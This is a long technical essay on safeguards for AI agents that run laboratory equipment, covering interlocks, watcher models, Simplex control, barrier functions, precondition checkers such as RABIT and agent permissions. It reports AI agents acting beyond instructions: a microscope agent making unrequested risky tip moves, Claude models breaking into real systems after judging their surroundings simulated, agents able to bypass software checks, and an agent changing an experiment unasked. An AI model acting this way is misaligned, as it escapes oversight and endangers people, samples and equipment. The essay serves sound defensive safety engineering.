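Some errors can get past both the agent and the checker. In *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), Panapitiya says that the model tends to lose track of its instructions as a conversation grows longer, and the unguided checker receives that same long conversation. Agents also often left out a necessary cooling step when the chemist's request did not mention it, and a checker that works from the same request is unlikely to add it. One agent asked a calculation tool about "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia", so a correctly written program returned the wrong concentration. These are common-cause failures,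 like the errors of two sensors calibrated against the same inaccurate thermometer.

Models can also overrate plans when they review them. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o grade every model's plans for feasibility under safety constraints. It gave its own plans an average of 78.4 out of 100, but only 32.9 per cent of them matched the experts' plans. Plans written by people averaged 88.4, and 85.4 per cent of them matched. Some of the unmatched plans may have been sound alternatives. GPT-4o also gave Claude 4 Sonnet's plans an average of 82.3, although only 41.5 per cent matched, so using another company's model as the reviewer would not necessarily solve the problem.

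People miss errors too. An expert engineer working with AutoLabs improved most of its protocols but overlooked some missing stirring commands and one command that set the stirring rate to zero. Panapitiya and colleagues rely mainly on a conventional rule-based program for the final step, which turns the protocol into a file for the robot. They found that language models could not be trusted to produce a fully accurate file.

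### Putting a number on the risk

An atomic force microscope maps a surface by moving a fine tip over it, and a careless movement can break the tip or scratch the sample. In *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) had agents operate a real one. The journal version, *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, reports that GPT-4o departed from its instructions in 5.7 per cent of 300 trials. In one case, the researchers told it only to change the cantilever, the tiny beam that holds the tip, but it also moved the tip in potentially risky ways. They call such unrequested actions "sleepwalking".

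The preprint gives the figure as 15 per cent, but its error categories then add up to 38 per cent rather than the stated 29. With the journal's figure they add up to 29, so that figure is probably correct.

Neither number applies directly to another laboratory. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and not every departure from instructions was dangerous. The agents were also more reliable with more detailed prompts, so rewriting a paragraph of instructions could change the failure rate.

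A laboratory could measure the rate for its own agent, but this would take a large number of trials. If the true chance of a dangerous error is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to fall below 5 per cent, n must be at least about

n ≈ 3/p

A laboratory needs about 300 trials without a dangerous error to show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent makes one less than once in 100 trials. Showing a rate below once in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such trials, or three weeks of continuous running at ten minutes per trial. The researchers ran 100 microscope tasks three times each, and the repeats were not fully independent, so even a perfect score on all 300 trials would have supported a slightly weaker claim than once in 100.

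The result would apply only to that version of the model, with those instructions and that mix of tasks. An agent that writes new procedures will keep taking on tasks outside that mix. A cut-out is easier to test because its sensor and relay do the same job every time.

This comparison makes the cut-out look slightly safer than it is, because its failure rate covers broken parts but not a badly chosen threshold, and nobody can calculate how often a designer will choose badly. But a chemist can check a threshold of 140 °C against a reagent's data sheet, whereas nobody can determine every command a language model might issue by inspecting its weights.

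The microscope study also tested a way to restrict the agent. The researchers divided the instrument's functions into general and critical operations, and gave the agent no documentation for the critical ones, such as laser alignment. However, they classed tip control as a general operation, so the restriction would not have prevented the risky tip movements. Withholding documentation also only reduces the chance of a bad command and does not block it, because an agent might guess a critical command or know it from its training data.

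### When the model is too slow

The models that Mandal and colleagues tested had mean response times between 6.89 and 17.31 seconds. The blocked chip in the earlier example fails after 2.5 seconds, so even the fastest model would be too late. Newer models may respond sooner, but a safeguard has to meet its deadline every time, and a low average doesn't rule out slow replies. A model that runs on a remote server can also lose its connection.

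This premise doesn't apply to slower hazards, such as the overheating block or a gradual clog.

An agent that is too slow to monitor directly can write a fast script to do it. People can read and test the script, but it may contain the agent's mistakes. It is also not an interlock if the agent can edit it.

### A second model as a watcher

A laboratory could have another model watch the agent that runs the experiment, rather than trusting that agent. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for a self-driving lab with three mobile robots. It uses ordinary, depth and infrared cameras to look for fires, missing protective equipment and people who may have had an accident. A vision-language model then decides how to respond. The system can warn staff and try to move robots away from a fire, which their lithium batteries could make worse. In tests,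 it spotted 88 per cent of possible hazards, and 95 per cent of its decisions were correct.

These rates are too low for a primary safeguard. Even SIL 1, the lowest safety grade, allows at most one failure in 10 demands, and Chemist Eye misses 12 per cent of hazards before it makes any decision. If the 95 per cent applies only to the hazards it spots, Chemist Eye handles 0.88 × 0.95 ≈ 84 per cent of all hazards correctly and fails on about one in six.

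A learned model could still be worth having as an extra layer. Suppose a heater's cut-out fails once in 100 demands, and a model that can also turn off the heater fails independently once in six. Both would then fail together only about once in 600 demands. But a model's average failure rate across several kinds of hazard can hide a high rate for one of them, which in a microfluidic lab might be a clear solvent leaking from clear tubing.

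False alarms are a separate problem, because nothing is wrong most of the time. In the next table's illustrative example, one real hazard occurs each year. A watcher checks the rig once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, and detects 88 per cent of real hazards.

| Chance of a false alarm per check | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5,256 | About 1 in 6,000 |
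| 1 in 1,000 | 526 | About 1 in 600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | About 1 in 7 |

A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about ten false alarms a week. Staff would probably start to ignore them, as the Therac-25's operators did. If the monitoring model stops the rig without human approval, each false alarm could ruin an experiment.

The watcher should have its own camera and instructions, and ideally a different company's model. This would not remove every shared weakness, because Sun and colleagues describe the neglect of transparent objects as systemic, and Setty and colleagues' image model also missed most air bubbles.

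The most useful precaution is to limit what the monitoring model can do. If it can alert an operator or bring the rig to a safe state, but cannot restart the rig or override an interlock, its mistakes will mostly waste time and samples.

### Telling a simulation from live equipment

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests after discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. A laboratory agent could make a similar mistake. The agent that ran RoboChem-Flex for Bai and colleagues built a virtual copy of the apparatus before its physical trials. An agent that mistakes the real rig for such a copy may try something that it would never knowingly do on real equipment.

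A software setting is a weak barrier between simulation and real operation, because an agent could change it and a researcher could forget to. A key switch that disconnects the pumps, heater and solenoid valves from their power supply is much safer. With the key in the "simulation" position, the agent cannot start a pump or turn on the heater, even if it is wrong about which mode it is in. The valves move to their resting positions when they lose power, so the designer has to make sure that this combination of positions is safe.

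### What European law will require

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will apply to safety functions that use AI. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of product that an independent body must assess. Two of these are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machinery with such systems built in. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* notes that a manufacturer's own declaration of conformity will not be enough for these products.

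Both categories depend on what performs the safety function. An agent that chooses the temperature does not perform that function if a fixed cut-out prevents overheating, but it does if the manufacturer removes the cut-out and relies on the agent to turn off the heater. The regulation therefore gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep safety functions out of learned models.

A Model Hardware Standard file that limits a robot arm's speed may be a regulated safety component, as TNW suggests. But a fixed speed limit does not learn, so it should not fall into either machine-learning category just because an AI model reads it.

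It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model whose weights no longer change, as is usual for deployed language models. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that a system trained before deployment can still count if its designers gave it the ability to adapt its behaviour based on that training. This commentator's interpretation is not binding, but a manufacturer would be unwise to assume that freezing a model avoids the requirement.

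According to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, the regulation excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". A rig that a research group builds for one series of experiments and then dismantles is probably exempt. A general-purpose robot arm bought by a laboratory is probably still covered, because its manufacturer did not design it specially for research. A self-driving lab meant to run for years may not count as temporary.

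The regulation applies to machinery put into service as well as machinery on the market, so building equipment in-house does not by itself exempt it. The legal text on EUR-Lex also covers partly completed machinery. A laboratory with an exempt rig still has its ordinary duties to protect staff.

### Faults that no rule lists

Much of the evidence against learned safeguards comes from models that developers have since replaced, and replacements can be much better. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 38.6 per cent of the dangerous cases correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash 66.7 per cent. In the single-agent version of AutoLabs, replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini reduced errors in chemical quantities by 75 per cent.

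GPT-5.2 had a much better overall safety score than GPT-4o but did slightly worse on the dangerous cases, scoring 67.1 per cent against 70.0. A difference that small may be chance. Rapid progress makes failure rates harder to establish, because each new model would need its own three weeks of trials. A laboratory could keep using the version it had tested, but would miss later improvements.

A better reason to involve models in safety is that they can detect faults nobody thought to list. If a new reagent decomposes below the cut-out's threshold, a model that reads the reagent's data sheet might flag the problem before the experiment starts. There is some evidence that models can do this. noze reports that in another Model Hardware Standard pilot, a system detected bubbles in a tube and suggested removing them with a centrifuge. Möller and colleagues' agent detected that its program had been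 recording failed measurements as real results.

This is a good argument for adding a model, but not for removing the cut-out. A model might overlook the new reagent, and a relay might stick, but neither failure makes the other more likely. QuEra let Claude adjust the lasers of a quantum computer, but according to elmerdata.ai, the company's limits, interlocks and emergency stops work at the hardware interface, independently of the model.

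A model's review is most useful before the run, when there is time for it and no liquid is moving. The model could then make the limits stricter for that experiment but not relax them. If it identifies a reagent that decomposes at 100 °C, it can prompt a chemist to use the key to lower the cut-out from 140 to 80 °C. If it is wrong about the reagent, the reaction runs cooler than necessary and the laboratory loses some product.

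## Limits on values and rules on sequence

An interlock protects equipment best when it rarely has to act, so a software safety filter should stop most of an agent's bad commands first. The filter checks each command against limits and blocks or corrects any that violate them before they reach the hardware.

Some of these limits apply to a quantity, such as a flow rate or a temperature. Others apply to the order of steps, and engineers usually write them as preconditions, which are facts about the equipment that must be true before a command may run, such as "the waste valve is open". Most chips need both kinds, because a flow that is harmless while the outlet is open can split the chip when the outlet is closed.

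### A trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture lets an untrusted controller run a machine while a simpler, trusted one is ready to take over. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that does the everyday work but has no safety guarantee, a safe controller that handles dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally used the architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *GURU* (2026) credits it to a 2001 paper by Sha and traces its later use in flight control and spacecraft.

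The arrangement suits language models because the monitor only needs to measure the state of the machine. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a variant called Black-Box Simplex for controllers whose internals are unavailable, and a model that runs on another company's server fits that description. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this kind of protection where engineers cannot fully verify a learned system. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicate controllers share design faults, so the backup should differ from the main controller.

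On a chip that keeps cells alive, an agent might adjust the dose of a drug. The backup is a few lines of fixed code that can only hold the chip at 37 °C and pump fresh medium at a constant rate. If the agent lets the temperature drift, the monitor switches control to the backup and the cells survive, whereas an interlock that stopped every pump would protect the chip but starve the cells.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent harm. Nobody can predict which command an agent will send, so the monitor has to allow for the worst one that the hardware will accept. On the blocked chip, the pressure climbs by 0.2 bar per second at a flow of 1 microlitre per second, and the chip fails at 2 bar. Suppose that the monitor checks the pressure every 0.1 seconds and the backup needs another 0.02 seconds to stop the pump. The pressure can rise by 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.024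 bar in that time, so the monitor could switch at 1.97 bar if the flow stayed at 1 microlitre per second. But the agent could speed up the pump just after a check. If the pump can deliver 10 microlitres per second, the pressure can rise by 0.24 bar before the backup stops it, so the monitor has to switch at 1.76 bar. Capping the pump at 2 microlitres per second would raise the switching point to about 1.95 bar.

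### The smallest safe correction

Under Simplex, the agent has either full control or none. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a number, h, that is positive while the equipment is within its limit and zero at the limit. For pressure, h can simply be the remaining margin, Pmax − P. The filter lets this margin shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

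The designer chooses the constant γ. If a controller uses up the margin as fast as this rule allows, the margin decays as h(0)e^(−γt) and never reaches zero. The filter passes on any command that satisfies the rule and replaces any other command with the closest one that does.

To apply the rule to a pump, the filter needs a model of how flow affects pressure. Liquid enters the tubing at the pump's rate, Q, and leaves through the outlet at a rate of P/R, where R is the channel's resistance. The difference stretches the tubing, which stores a volume C for each bar:

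dP/dt = (Q − P/R)/C

The barrier rule limits dP/dt to γ(Pmax − P), so the filter can permit any flow that satisfies

Q ≤ P/R + Cγ(Pmax − P)

For the blocked chip, C is 5 microlitres per bar, P is 1.5 bar when the blockage occurs and Pmax is 2 bar. With γ at 0.1 per second, the second term is 5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25 microlitres per second. The first term depends on the resistance the filter uses.

| Resistance in the filter's model | P/R | Highest permitted flow | Result if the agent requests 1 µL/s |
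|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite, which is correct for a blocked channel | 0 | 0.25 µL/s | The filter reduces the flow to 0.25 µL/s |
| 1.5 bar·s/µL, measured before the blockage | 1 µL/s | 1.25 µL/s | The request passes unchanged |

With the old resistance, the chip fails after 2.5 seconds, the same as with no filter. The limit loosens as the danger grows, because a higher pressure would push more liquid out of an open channel. At 2 bar the limit is 1.33 microlitres per second whatever the value of γ, because the second term is zero at that pressure.

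The filter could use a reading from a flow sensor on the waste line in place of P/R. That would give the correct limit of 0.25 microlitres per second as soon as the outflow stopped, but only if the sensor worked.

A simpler solution is to assume that the outlet is always blocked. With γ at 0.1 per second, this would limit the flow to 0.25 microlitres per second at 1.5 bar, even in normal running. With γ at 1 per second, the filter permits 2.5 microlitres per second at 1.5 bar and begins to reduce a flow of 1 microlitre per second only above 1.8 bar. A larger γ makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly, so it has to check the pressure many times a second.

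A pressure switch that cuts the pump's power at 1.8 bar does nearly the same job without a model. It has one setting, and a technician can test it by raising the pressure. The switch is the better choice for a complete blockage, which ends the experiment anyway.

The filter is more useful when the channel is only partly clogged. If a deposit raises the resistance from 1.5 to 2 bar·s/µL, a flow of 1 microlitre per second would eventually bring the pressure to 2 bar, and the switch would end the experiment before then. With the filter that assumes a blocked outlet, the flow would settle at about 0.91 microlitres per second and the pressure at 1.82 bar, so the experiment could continue. A switch could still protect the chip if the filter failed, but it would have to be set slightly higher, perhaps at 1.9 bar.

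A correction that is safe for the chip can still spoil the data. Suppose an agent requests 0.8 microlitres per second of reagent A and 0.4 of reagent B, a ratio of 2:1, but the filter permits a total of 0.8. The filter usually chooses the safe command that minimises the sum of the squared changes, which takes 0.2 from each flow. The chip then receives 0.6 of A and 0.2 of B, a ratio of 3:1. If the optimiser records the result as 2:1, its data will be wrong. The filter should scale both flows by the same factor when the ratio matters, and it should always report the flows it actually sent.

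### What Safe-SDL proves and what it proposes

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework that a group of Chinese universities and institutes published in February, applies barrier functions to self-driving labs in general. It combines them with an operational design domain, a concept from self-driving cars that describes the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. The framework writes these conditions as functions of the lab's state that must stay at or below zero. For a chip, P − 1.8 ≤ 0 would limit the pressure P to 1.8 bar. Other functions could cover temperatures, reagent stocks or which chemicals may come into contact.

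The framework also treats each physical operation as a transaction, an idea from databases, where a change either happens completely or not at all. A request for 10 microlitres of reagent A would go through six phases:

1. **Create.** The agent submits the request, and the software logs it along with the agent's reasoning.
2. **Read.** The software locks the pump and valves so that no other process can use them, and records the current sensor readings.
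3. **Undergo.** A digital twin, which is a simulation that sensor data keeps up to date, runs the whole operation, including the states in between.
4. **Test.** The software checks the simulated results against the operational design domain and the barrier functions.
5. **Do.** The hardware delivers the dose. The software aborts if the sensors depart too far from the prediction.
6. **Confirm.** The software checks that the final state matches the request and releases the locks.

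Only the barrier functions have a mathematical guarantee, which comes from earlier work in control theory. Equipment that starts within its limits stays within them, provided that the model is accurate, the controller can measure and act continuously, and the actuators are strong enough to hold the system back. The blocked channel makes the model inaccurate. Actuators can also be too weak to control temperature. A filter can turn off a heater, but this won't stop a reaction that already produces heat faster than the walls remove it, so the temperature limit has to be well below the point where that happens.

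*Safe-SDL* acknowledges that laboratories send commands one at a time, which the continuous theory does not cover, and proposes the six phases to address this. It does not prove that the guarantee still holds when the theory and the phases are combined.

The practical evidence is weaker still. In the framework's main example, an AI planner issues a command to add a catalyst all at once. The digital twin predicts a spike to 300 °C, the software rejects the command, and the planner switches to adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. *Safe-SDL* calls this a documented intervention but does not name the reaction, the reactor or the date, so it is best read as an illustration. *Safe-SDL* also cites language models' poor results on LabSafety Bench, which are a reason to want a safeguard but not evidence that this one works. The document is labelled Version 1.0 and leaves deployment results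 to later versions.

Some of the same researchers published a follow-up, *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in October. The safety software is still "proposed" and has not yet been validated on hardware. This version monitors rules written in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements that must hold over a period, such as "the temperature stays below its limit for the next ten minutes". The software divides the distance to each limit by a fixed scale so that different quantities are comparable, and takes the smallest result as the safety margin. If the margin becomes too small or a sensor reading is out of date, the software blocks further commands and starts a safe response. It also keeps monitoring during long waits, when an agent might not be checking anything.

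The example rule in the follow-up covers temperature, contact force and the distance between a robot and glassware. Zhang and colleagues state that pressure hazards outside the specification need separate controls and human approval. The rule as written would not protect a microfluidic lab against pressure from a blocked channel.

Google has tested a related system on real equipment, although not on a microfluidic chip. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, which draws on *Safe-SDL* and connects an agent to a liquid handler. Each block of commands must run successfully on a copy of the digital twin before the hardware receives it. In one trial, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulator rejected the move because the tips span 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2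 millimetres long, and the agent switched to seven tips.

Mixing coated the insides of seven of the eight tips with concentrated dye, which later washed into the samples and added about 41 per cent to the dose. The eighth tip had stayed dry, so its correct result looked about 28 per cent too low. The agent traced the cause by repeating the test with a different tip left dry. VERID's simulator had not predicted the error because it tracks volumes, positions and time but did not model liquid clinging to plastic. A similar simulator for a chip could easily miss reagent left behind in a dead end or on a channel wall.

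### Rollback after the reagents have mixed

*Safe-SDL* calls for "appropriate rollback" when an operation fails but does not define the term. A database can undo a half-finished change because it keeps the old values, but no command can separate reagents A and B once they have mixed.

*Safe-SDL* presents *UniLabOS* (2025), a laboratory operating system, as a working example of its principles, but rollback has a narrower meaning in UniLabOS. When a pump moves liquid between containers, the software updates its record only after the device confirms the transfer and any available sensors agree. Otherwise, it rolls the record back and reports an error. *Safe-SDL* and *UniLabOS* both call their protocol CRUTD, but in UniLabOS the letters stand for create, read, update, transfer and delete.

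Rolling back the record prevents the software from recording a transfer that never happened, but it can introduce an error when a transfer is incomplete. Suppose a pump delivers 6 of the requested 10 microlitres of A into a droplet of B and then loses its connection. After the rollback, the record shows no A in the droplet. If the agent retries, the droplet receives 16 microlitres of A in total. It would be safer for the software to mark the droplet's contents as unknown and forbid a retry until a person or an instrument has measured them.

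Zhang and colleagues come closer to solving this. They note that their protocol coordinates software state, while whether an operation can be physically reversed depends on the operation and the device. In their design, a device's description marks operations with irreversible effects as "non-compensable", and the software can then require a higher level of approval or prohibit automatic retries.

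How much this matters on a chip depends on what the droplet contains. If it holds ordinary reagents, the software can send it to waste and make another, as AlphaFlow did routinely, and the mistake wastes only a few microlitres. But if the droplet holds the only cells taken from a patient, they cannot be replaced, so the check has to come before the injection.

After an interruption, resuming is sometimes better than rolling back. When a communication failure interrupted VERID while it was diluting the last of four dyes, the record of completed steps let it resume from that point. Rolling back would have meant repeating the work on the first three dyes.

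### Preconditions at the Hein Lab

The Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia studies organic chemistry with a robot arm that carries vials between devices. The glass door on one device, a powder dispenser, has broken more than once because a programmer forgot the command to open it. The arm and the door each worked as designed, so a limit inside either device would not have helped.

*RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes software that catches such mistakes. The software dates from before agents commonly ran laboratories, and it targets the mistakes of inexperienced researchers. The team collected rules from three months of recorded commands, existing scripts and the lab's staff. Eleven are general, such as "Device door cannot be closed when the robot is inside the device". Four apply only to the Hein Lab, including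 one that requires a red dot on the centrifuge to face north before the arm loads a vial.

RABIT stores facts about each device as variables, such as whether a door is open or whether the arm is holding something. Each action has preconditions and also postconditions, which are facts that should be true afterwards. To move the arm into a device, for example, the door must be open, and afterwards the arm should be inside. RABIT handles every command in the same way:

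1. It intercepts the command and compares the preconditions with the current state. If one does not hold, it stops the experiment and alerts the user.
2. If the command moves the arm and a simulator is available, it checks the path for collisions.
3. It works out the state that the command should produce, and then lets the device run the command.
4. It asks the devices for their actual state. If this differs from the expected state, it reports a malfunction and stops.

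These checks add about 0.03 seconds to a command without the simulator and about 2 seconds with it. Most of the longer delay comes from the simulator's graphical interface, which the team planned to bypass.

To test RABIT, the team asked a colleague to introduce mistakes into scripts as a naive programmer might. They ran the trials on a copy of the lab with two cheaper arms and some cardboard devices. Even a simple task allows many errors. Systopia, the group that built the copy, explains on its page *Robotic Arm Testbed* that dispensing one dose requires the door to open, close and open again, each time at the right point in the arm's movements.

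| Version of RABIT | Mistakes caught, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Original | 8 |
| After changes to RABIT | 12 |
| With the simulator as well | 13 |

RABIT caught every error involving the door and never raised a false alarm. After the changes, it also caught all six mistakes that could have broken expensive equipment, and most of those it still missed would have caused less damage. But the team made the changes after seeing which mistakes it had missed, so the original result of 8 out of 16 is the fairer test. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 75 per cent. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating their figures as the likelihood of catching errors in practice.

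The original version of RABIT missed a collision between the two arms. Each arm used its own coordinate system, and when the team tried to convert both to a shared one, the positions were off by an average of 3 centimetres. The team instead made the arms take turns or kept them on opposite sides of an imaginary wall. RABIT also missed a run in which the arm never picked up its vial, because the gripper had no sensor to detect one. It also raised no alarm when an arm failed to carry out a command to move to an impossible position and did not report an error.

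To set up the rules, a Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours entering details of the equipment, and the team then spent about four more correcting errors such as a minus sign that should have been a plus. Wattoo and colleagues acknowledge that stopping the experiment after every violation can be unsafe, since it might leave the arm holding an open vial of a volatile substance.

RABIT modifies the lab's Python scripts so that each command passes through it. This is adequate for catching a researcher's honest mistakes, but an agent that can write its own code could bypass RABIT, perhaps unintentionally, by opening a separate connection to a device. RABIT is therefore a useful filter but not an interlock.

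### Rules written for agents

Nobody appears to have published detection rates from a working laboratory for a direct successor to RABIT. The closest later work is *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which uses a language model to translate written safety rules into automatic checks. For instance, it can turn a warning not to mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite into a check that stops a robot from pouring one into a container holding the other. This addresses the hours of manual setup that RABIT required, but Yang and colleagues tested LabGuard only in simulation.

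They tested the checks on 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones. With rules translated by hand, the checks caught 54 of the unsafe scenarios. The other 16 needed types of rule that nobody had programmed, such as one that tracks the heat from a reaction. With rules translated by the model, the checks caught 41, so better translation could catch 13 more.

The paper's main result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5 to 23.8 per cent in simulations. The first figure comes from using rules translated by a general-purpose model, and the second from using rules translated by the improved version. Checks were in place in both cases, so the fall shows the effect of better translation, not the effect of adding checks to a laboratory.

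Newer systems for agents check some preconditions on every request. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), before an agent's proposal can become an instrument command, the software checks, among other things, that the emergency stop is not active, that the sample exists and that the instrument is free and in a suitable state. *PUDA* (2026) describes a system in which agents write protocols but only driver functions that people have reviewed can move the hardware. Its general checks cover a protocol's structure and whether each command exists. A protocol that opened two reagent valves at once could pass both checks, so the rule against it would have to be in the driver or another device-specific check.

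### Valve rules for a chip

RABIT's method transfers well to the chip with reagent A, reagent B, a wash and a waste valve. The rules that exclude forbidden valve combinations become preconditions, but they are not enough. A script could run A to waste, close A and then open B without washing the channel. Every valve combination in this sequence is allowed, but B would mix with any A left in the channel. To prevent this, the software must also record the last reagent to enter the channel.

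| Command | Preconditions | Expected reading afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Open waste | None | No flow yet |
| Open A | Waste open; B and wash closed for at least 20 ms; last reagent is not B | Flow at the outlet |
| Open B | Waste open; A and wash closed for at least 20 ms; last reagent is not A | Flow at the outlet |
| Open wash | Waste open; A and B closed for at least 20 ms | Flow at the outlet |
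| Close A, B or wash | None | No flow at the outlet |
| Close waste | A, B and wash closed for at least 20 ms | Steady pressure in the channel |

The software clears its record of the last reagent only after enough wash has passed through the channel. If the channel holds 2 microlitres, the rule might require 10 microlitres at the outlet. The software should measure this volume with a flow sensor, because if it used a timer, it would record a wash as complete even when the channel was clogged.

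The chip is easier to check than a robot arm because its valves have only a few possible states. Five valve combinations are allowed, the last reagent can be A, B or neither, and there are eight possible commands (open or close for each valve), which makes at most 5 × 3 × 8 = 120 cases. A short program can test them all to prove that no permitted command leads from an allowed combination to a forbidden one. The proof doesn't cover valves that fail to open or close as commanded.

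The expected readings are meant to detect valves that fail to respond to commands. On a platform without sensors, such as Brower and colleagues', the software can only read back its own commands, so a check after each action would always succeed. It would miss a stuck membrane for the same reason that RABIT missed the absent vial. A flow sensor at the outlet would reveal an inlet that stayed open, because liquid would keep flowing after the command to close it. The sensor might not reveal an empty reagent bottle, because the supply pressure would push gas through the channel instead. The chip needs a bubble detector to detect an empty bottle.

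The collision between two arms also has a counterpart in microfluidics. If one program controls the valves and another controls a syringe pump, the valve program may correctly detect that all the inlets are closed and shut the waste valve while the pump program starts to push liquid against a closed inlet. Each command is valid under the rules of the program that sent it. The remedy is to put both devices under one set of rules that lets the pump start only when a path to waste is open, and lets that path close only when the pump is stopped.

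The speed of checks is more of a problem on a chip than at the Hein Lab. A check takes 30 milliseconds, while a membrane valve closes in 7 to 20. If the software checked each of the six steps in a peristaltic pump's cycle, the pump could complete only about five cycles per second. It makes more sense to check once before the pump starts and let the valve controller run a fixed, tested cycle.

When a command fails a check, the software can refuse it, explain why, and let the experiment continue, whereas RABIT stops the whole experiment. For example, if A is flowing to waste and the agent asks to open B, the software can refuse and leave A flowing. This is safe but uses up reagent, so a timer should close the inlet if the agent does not send a valid command soon. The timer can always do this because closing an inlet has no preconditions.

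The valve rules can also improve the pressure filter. When the software closes the waste valve, the filter can immediately treat the channel's resistance as infinite. A clog changes the resistance without any command, so the pressure switch is still necessary.

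## What an agent may do without asking

A safety filter can confirm that the waste valve is open before it lets liquid into a chip, but it will also let an agent pump the last of a patient's cells to waste, because every command in that sequence is valid. Preventing this requires limits on the agent's permissions. An engineer can calculate a pressure limit from the strength of the chip, but a person has to decide who may use up the last sample, preferably before the run starts.

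### The parts of a permission

A complete permission specifies the action, the device, the range of values, the amount of material, the duration, and who may grant or revoke it. In the illustrative example below, an agent tests a drug on cells in a chip over a weekend.

| Part | Example | What the agent could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Inject drug solution | Flush the cells out of the chip |
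| Device | Pump 2, which feeds chip 4 | Dose the untreated cells on chip 5 |
| Range | 0.1 to 1 µL/s | Tear the cells off the channel wall |
| Amount | 400 µL of drug solution | Use the whole supply on one failing step |
| Duration | Friday 18:00 to Monday 08:00 | Inject next month, when pump 2 holds something else |
| Authority | The project's biologist grants it, and anyone on duty can revoke it | Act on the approval of someone who doesn't know the experiment |

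The range alone gives little protection over a long run. In the 62 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning, a pump running at its permitted 1 microlitre per second would deliver 223 millilitres. The limit on amount would stop it after 400 microlitres, which it would reach in less than seven minutes at that speed.

Whoever grants the permission should understand the experiment. Revoking it should be easier than granting it, since a mistaken revocation usually ruins no more than one experiment. The permission should also state what happens if it is revoked during a step. Here, the drug pump should stop, but fresh medium should keep flowing so the cells don't starve.

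Measurements can use up material too. The blog elmerdata.ai notes that a command labelled "read" may start a measurement that consumes some of the sample or exposes it to light. It cites Virginie Ruetten, a scientist at the Janelia Research Campus who images zebrafish, as saying that device limits in the Model Hardware Standard keep an agent from bleaching a sample with too much laser power. But a power limit applies to each exposure separately, and a thousand permitted exposures can fade a dye as badly as a single excessive one. For a chip under a microscope, the permitted amount should therefore include a number of images or a total dose of light.

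### Spending a sample and changing the experiment

Permission to operate an instrument should not automatically include permission to use up a sample, change the experiment or write code that later runs unsupervised. Different people are often qualified to grant each of these permissions. An equipment engineer knows how fast a pump can safely run, but may not know which cells came from a patient who cannot give more.

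Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, among the first to try the Model Hardware Standard, let their agent do the first three. They connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and several cameras to measure a dose-response curve, which shows how strongly a substance acts at a series of dilutions. They used a coloured dye in place of a drug.

The team first induced six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. According to noze, the system blocked all six before any device moved. These checks are preconditions, like those in RABIT, and they cover how the instruments operate. Six tests is a small number, as noze notes. Even if the six were a random sample of all possible faults, a system that missed 39 per cent of faults would have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all six.

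The agent then ran the experiment with a top concentration of 200 micrograms per millilitre. The signal saturated at the high end, and the fitted curve had an R² below 0.9 (R² measures how closely a curve follows the data, and 1 is a perfect fit). Without consulting anyone, the agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration to 100, ran a fresh plate and accepted the result.

In that sequence, the agent decided that the data were too poor to keep, that a second plate was worth using, and that the concentration range should change. elmerdata.ai treats these as three separate grants of authority. It adds that the agent did not exceed its permission, because the Carnegie Mellon team had designed the workflow to let it make these decisions, but that the published account does not describe how the team set the boundary. An expert would probably have made the same choices, and a plate of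 dye costs little. Using a second plate of patient cells would need much more thought.

The third decision could also hide a fault. If the liquid handler had been delivering twice the intended dose to every well, halving the range might have produced a smooth curve with every concentration recorded at half its true value. An agent with this permission should have to keep the rejected plate and report the change, so that someone can look for another explanation.

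It also needs a limit on repeats. If a flawed assay has a one in ten chance of passing the R² test by luck, an agent allowed to run it five times has a 41 per cent chance of at least one pass.

Zihao Song, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, set up an agent to monitor a reaction that copies DNA through repeated heating and cooling. When the agent recognises a pattern suggesting it is time to stop, it asks the researcher whether to stop or continue. If the researcher chooses to stop, the agent ends the reaction and holds the sample at 4 °C, according to elmerdata.ai. Anthropic's one-line summary of the system, that it "halts the procedure at the right moment", omits the researcher's decision.

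An agent should always be free to stop for safety reasons, provided that the stop leads to a safe state. Ending a reaction because the data look complete is a scientific decision, and it may waste the sample if the agent is wrong. But if the agent asks first, the reaction continues while it waits. If each cycle takes a minute, a ten-minute wait allows ten more cycles.

### Code that runs after the agent has finished

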